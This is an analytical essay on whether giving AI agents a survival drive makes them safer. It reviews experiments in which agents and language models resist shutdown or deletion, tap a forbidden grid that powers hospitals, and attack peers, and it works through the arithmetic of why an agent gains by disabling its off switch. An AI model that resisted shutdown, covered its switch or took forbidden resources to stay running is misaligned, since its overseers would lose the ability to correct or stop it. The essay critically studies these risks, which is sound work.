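In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built an agent whose survival depends on what it says to others. Its health starts at 350 and can only fall, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. In each encounter, a partner makes a request in a polite or a businesslike style. The agent can answer or refuse, and can ask for protection by appealing to its vulnerability or offering an exchange. It can also refuse silently. Speaking and answering reduce its health, but a partner who agrees to protect the agent shields it from ageing during that encounter. The agent learns from its own history which words work with which partners, and favours the action that it expects will keep it alive longest.

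To find out what mortality contributed, Chen and Chen copied each of 400 agents into three versions after 60 encounters. In the mortal version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the reset version, the agent could be damaged during an encounter, but the program restored its health before the next one. In the fixed version, health never changed. Agents in the reset and fixed versions pursued an external score instead of a longer life.

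Choosing the right words raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in every version. In the mortal and reset versions, this immediately added about 0.3 encounters to the agent's expected remaining life. At the next encounter, the gain remained for the mortal agent but fell to zero for the reset agent. Over the next 40 encounters, mortal agents that used everything they had learned about styles and partners survived about one encounter longer than those that used only averages.

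The zero result follows from the design, since restoring an agent's health erases any difference in health. Chen and Chen also changed the agent's goal along with the reset, so smaller differences in behaviour are hard to attribute to either change. The experiment still illustrates that, with resets, an agent can learn to influence its partners, but their help no longer affects its future.

It offers little support for the argument about care. The partners followed scripts and had no needs, so the agent could not learn to protect them. The agent could only learn to persuade them to protect it, by finding out when appeals to its own vulnerability worked.

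### Language models facing starvation

Experiments with language models provide a different kind of evidence, because developers didn't train the models with a survival reward. Any preference the models show for staying alive probably comes from their training text and the instructions they received.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model in a simulated building for 13 turns. Each copy lost one unit of power per turn and shut down permanently at zero. In the scarcest version, a shared battery held just enough for all four to survive if each took 2.5 units. A forbidden grid supplied 10 units at a time, but the copies were told that it powered hospitals and homes. They could also give each other power.

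Across 11 models, shared vulnerability almost never produced cooperation, and the choice of model mattered more than the threat. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the forbidden grid about 31 times per run when power was scarce and 20 times when it was plentiful, while Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped it. Mohammadi and Yavari then added messages expressing guilt after violations and satisfaction after helpful acts. Under scarcity, Qwen's use of the grid fell from 60% of turns to 13%. As in the food-sharing experiment, behaviour improved when the researchers added a signal for it.

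Small changes in wording can affect how agents treat each other as much as the danger itself does. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two starving agents side by side with no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the instructions presented the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials.

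*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave newer models a harder choice. Five agents lived off a fishery that, in its scarcest version, could feed only four. They could write laws as short programs and vote on them, including laws that removed a member. They often proposed removals but rarely passed them, and in 97.5% of runs at least one agent starved or the fishery collapsed. In seven of the eight models, agents were more willing to vote for their own bill if it removed a peer than if it removed themselves (85% versus 3% for Qwen 3.5 122B).

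In a separate test of a single removal law, adding one sentence could change the share of agents approving their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed survival drive. When the group started with 100 units in reserve, proposals to remove members almost disappeared, and 27.5% of runs ended without starvation or collapse. The agents treated each other better when they had more resources, which is a problem for the idea that hardship will teach agents to care.

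### Why a surviving agent would resist shutdown

Permanent shutdown is a terminal state, so for an agent built to avoid such states, resisting shutdown is part of keeping its integrity.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive, and people have a 5% chance of switching it off at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its expected discounted return is 6.9, and disabling the switch raises that to 10. With γ = 0.99, disabling the switch raises it from about 17 to 100. Christov-Moore and colleagues want such agents to have foresight, but giving more weight to future rewards makes the incentive to disable the switch much larger.

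Agents with other goals often have a similar incentive to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, suppose an agent chooses between shutdown and three other permanent outcomes, and the reward for each is drawn at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be best, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown under three quarters of the reward functions. The theorem concerns optimal policies, though a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned ones. The theorem also doesn't predict which reward function a designer will pick, but one that rewards survival gives the agent a direct incentive to avoid shutdown.

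*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result from the off-switch game. If the agent has no doubt about its objective, it has a reason to turn off the switch's power over it, except when the person in control is perfectly rational. An agent that values only its own survival has even less reason to defer. Its objective doesn't refer to what people want, so their decision to press the switch gives it no evidence that staying on would be a mistake.

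In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown. The draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). A model with a survival objective could follow such a rule only if it were trained to put the rule ahead of survival.

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that "an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares priorities with people. Even if the first point is right, both dangers remain. The second is possible, but a robot and its owner can both want the power grid to keep running and still disagree about whether to shut the robot down. A vulnerable robot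 also has a reason to make itself less vulnerable, for example by copying itself or securing its own power supply.

The conflict is weaker for an agent rewarded for reducing its drives. If people switch it off at its set point, it loses no reward, so it has no reason to resist. A hungry agent would lose the reward for its next meal. But for the same reason, an agent that has just eaten has no reason to avoid walking off a cliff. If a designer fixes this by penalizing death, the agent again has a reason to resist shutdown.

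### Leaving shutdown out of the failure set

Designers who treat survival as a constraint have a more direct option, because they choose the failure set. They can give the forager an off switch that leads to a new absorbing state, Off, and leave Off out of the failure set. A forager in Off never reaches Dead, so Off belongs to the viability kernel. The survival constraint therefore permits any move into Off and gives the forager no reason to resist shutdown.

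The forager's task still gives it a reason to resist shutdown. If people have a 5% chance of switching it off after each step, the value of working and retreating from Safe falls from 5.26 to 3.72. Suppose the forager can spend one step, without reward, covering the switch so that nobody can press it again. Its best choice is then to cover the switch, because that has a value of 4.50, compared with 3.72 for leaving it uncovered.

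Language models show a similar split. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves the model to make a decision about its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The models resisted in some way in 26.4% of episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one comparison, replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the model's data reduced the share of episodes in which resistance blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%. Resistance in which the model cited its own fate fell from 10% of episodes to 3%, but resistance in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but we would expect this pattern if removing the threat to survival left the other motives in place.

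The designer could try to offset the forager's loss from shutdown by rewarding it for being off. Suppose Off has a fixed value of 5. At Safe, carrying on is worth 5.26, so the forager resists shutdown. At Edge, carrying on is worth 4.74, so it tries to get itself switched off. To make the forager indifferent in every state, the designer has to match the value of Off to the value of carrying on from each one, which requires knowing those values. Even then, an indifferent forager has no reason to keep the switch working.

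Leaving Off out of the failure set can also let the agent use it to avoid failure. Suppose a falling rock has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the forager at every step the forager stays on. If the forager can reach its own switch in time, switching off is the only action certain to avoid failure, so a strict constraint would require it to do so immediately. The forager could also grab the food, collect the 10, and switch itself off halfway down the slope. If the model treats Off as final, the forager has avoided Dead. To prevent this, the model must let a switched-off body keep falling and count the landing as a failure.

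Accidents cause a similar problem. A robot that people have switched off may be in the same physical condition as one whose battery has run flat. If both count as Off, the constraint no longer gives the robot a reason to recharge. The state therefore has to record how the robot stopped, and the robot must not be able to alter that record.

Treating shutdown as a pause removes some of the agent's reason to resist it. If people reliably restart the agent and the steps it spends switched off don't count, it loses no survival reward by being paused. This would work for repairs and updates but not for retirement. If people retired an agent that had learned to expect a restart, they would be deceiving it.

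Leaving shutdown out of the failure set removes one motive for resisting it, but only for agents that survive because of a constraint against entering that set. An agent rewarded for each step it stays alive, or for keeping its options open, still loses reward when it is shut down, so its objective gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

Making an agent care about others would not ensure that it accepts shutdown either. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, and it resisted in 10% of episodes. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, the agent resisted in 54%. Some of that resistance may have been good judgement, since a careful human assistant would also want to save the notes first. But an agent can resist shutdown for other people's sake as well as its own, and making it care more about them could make it harder to switch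 off.
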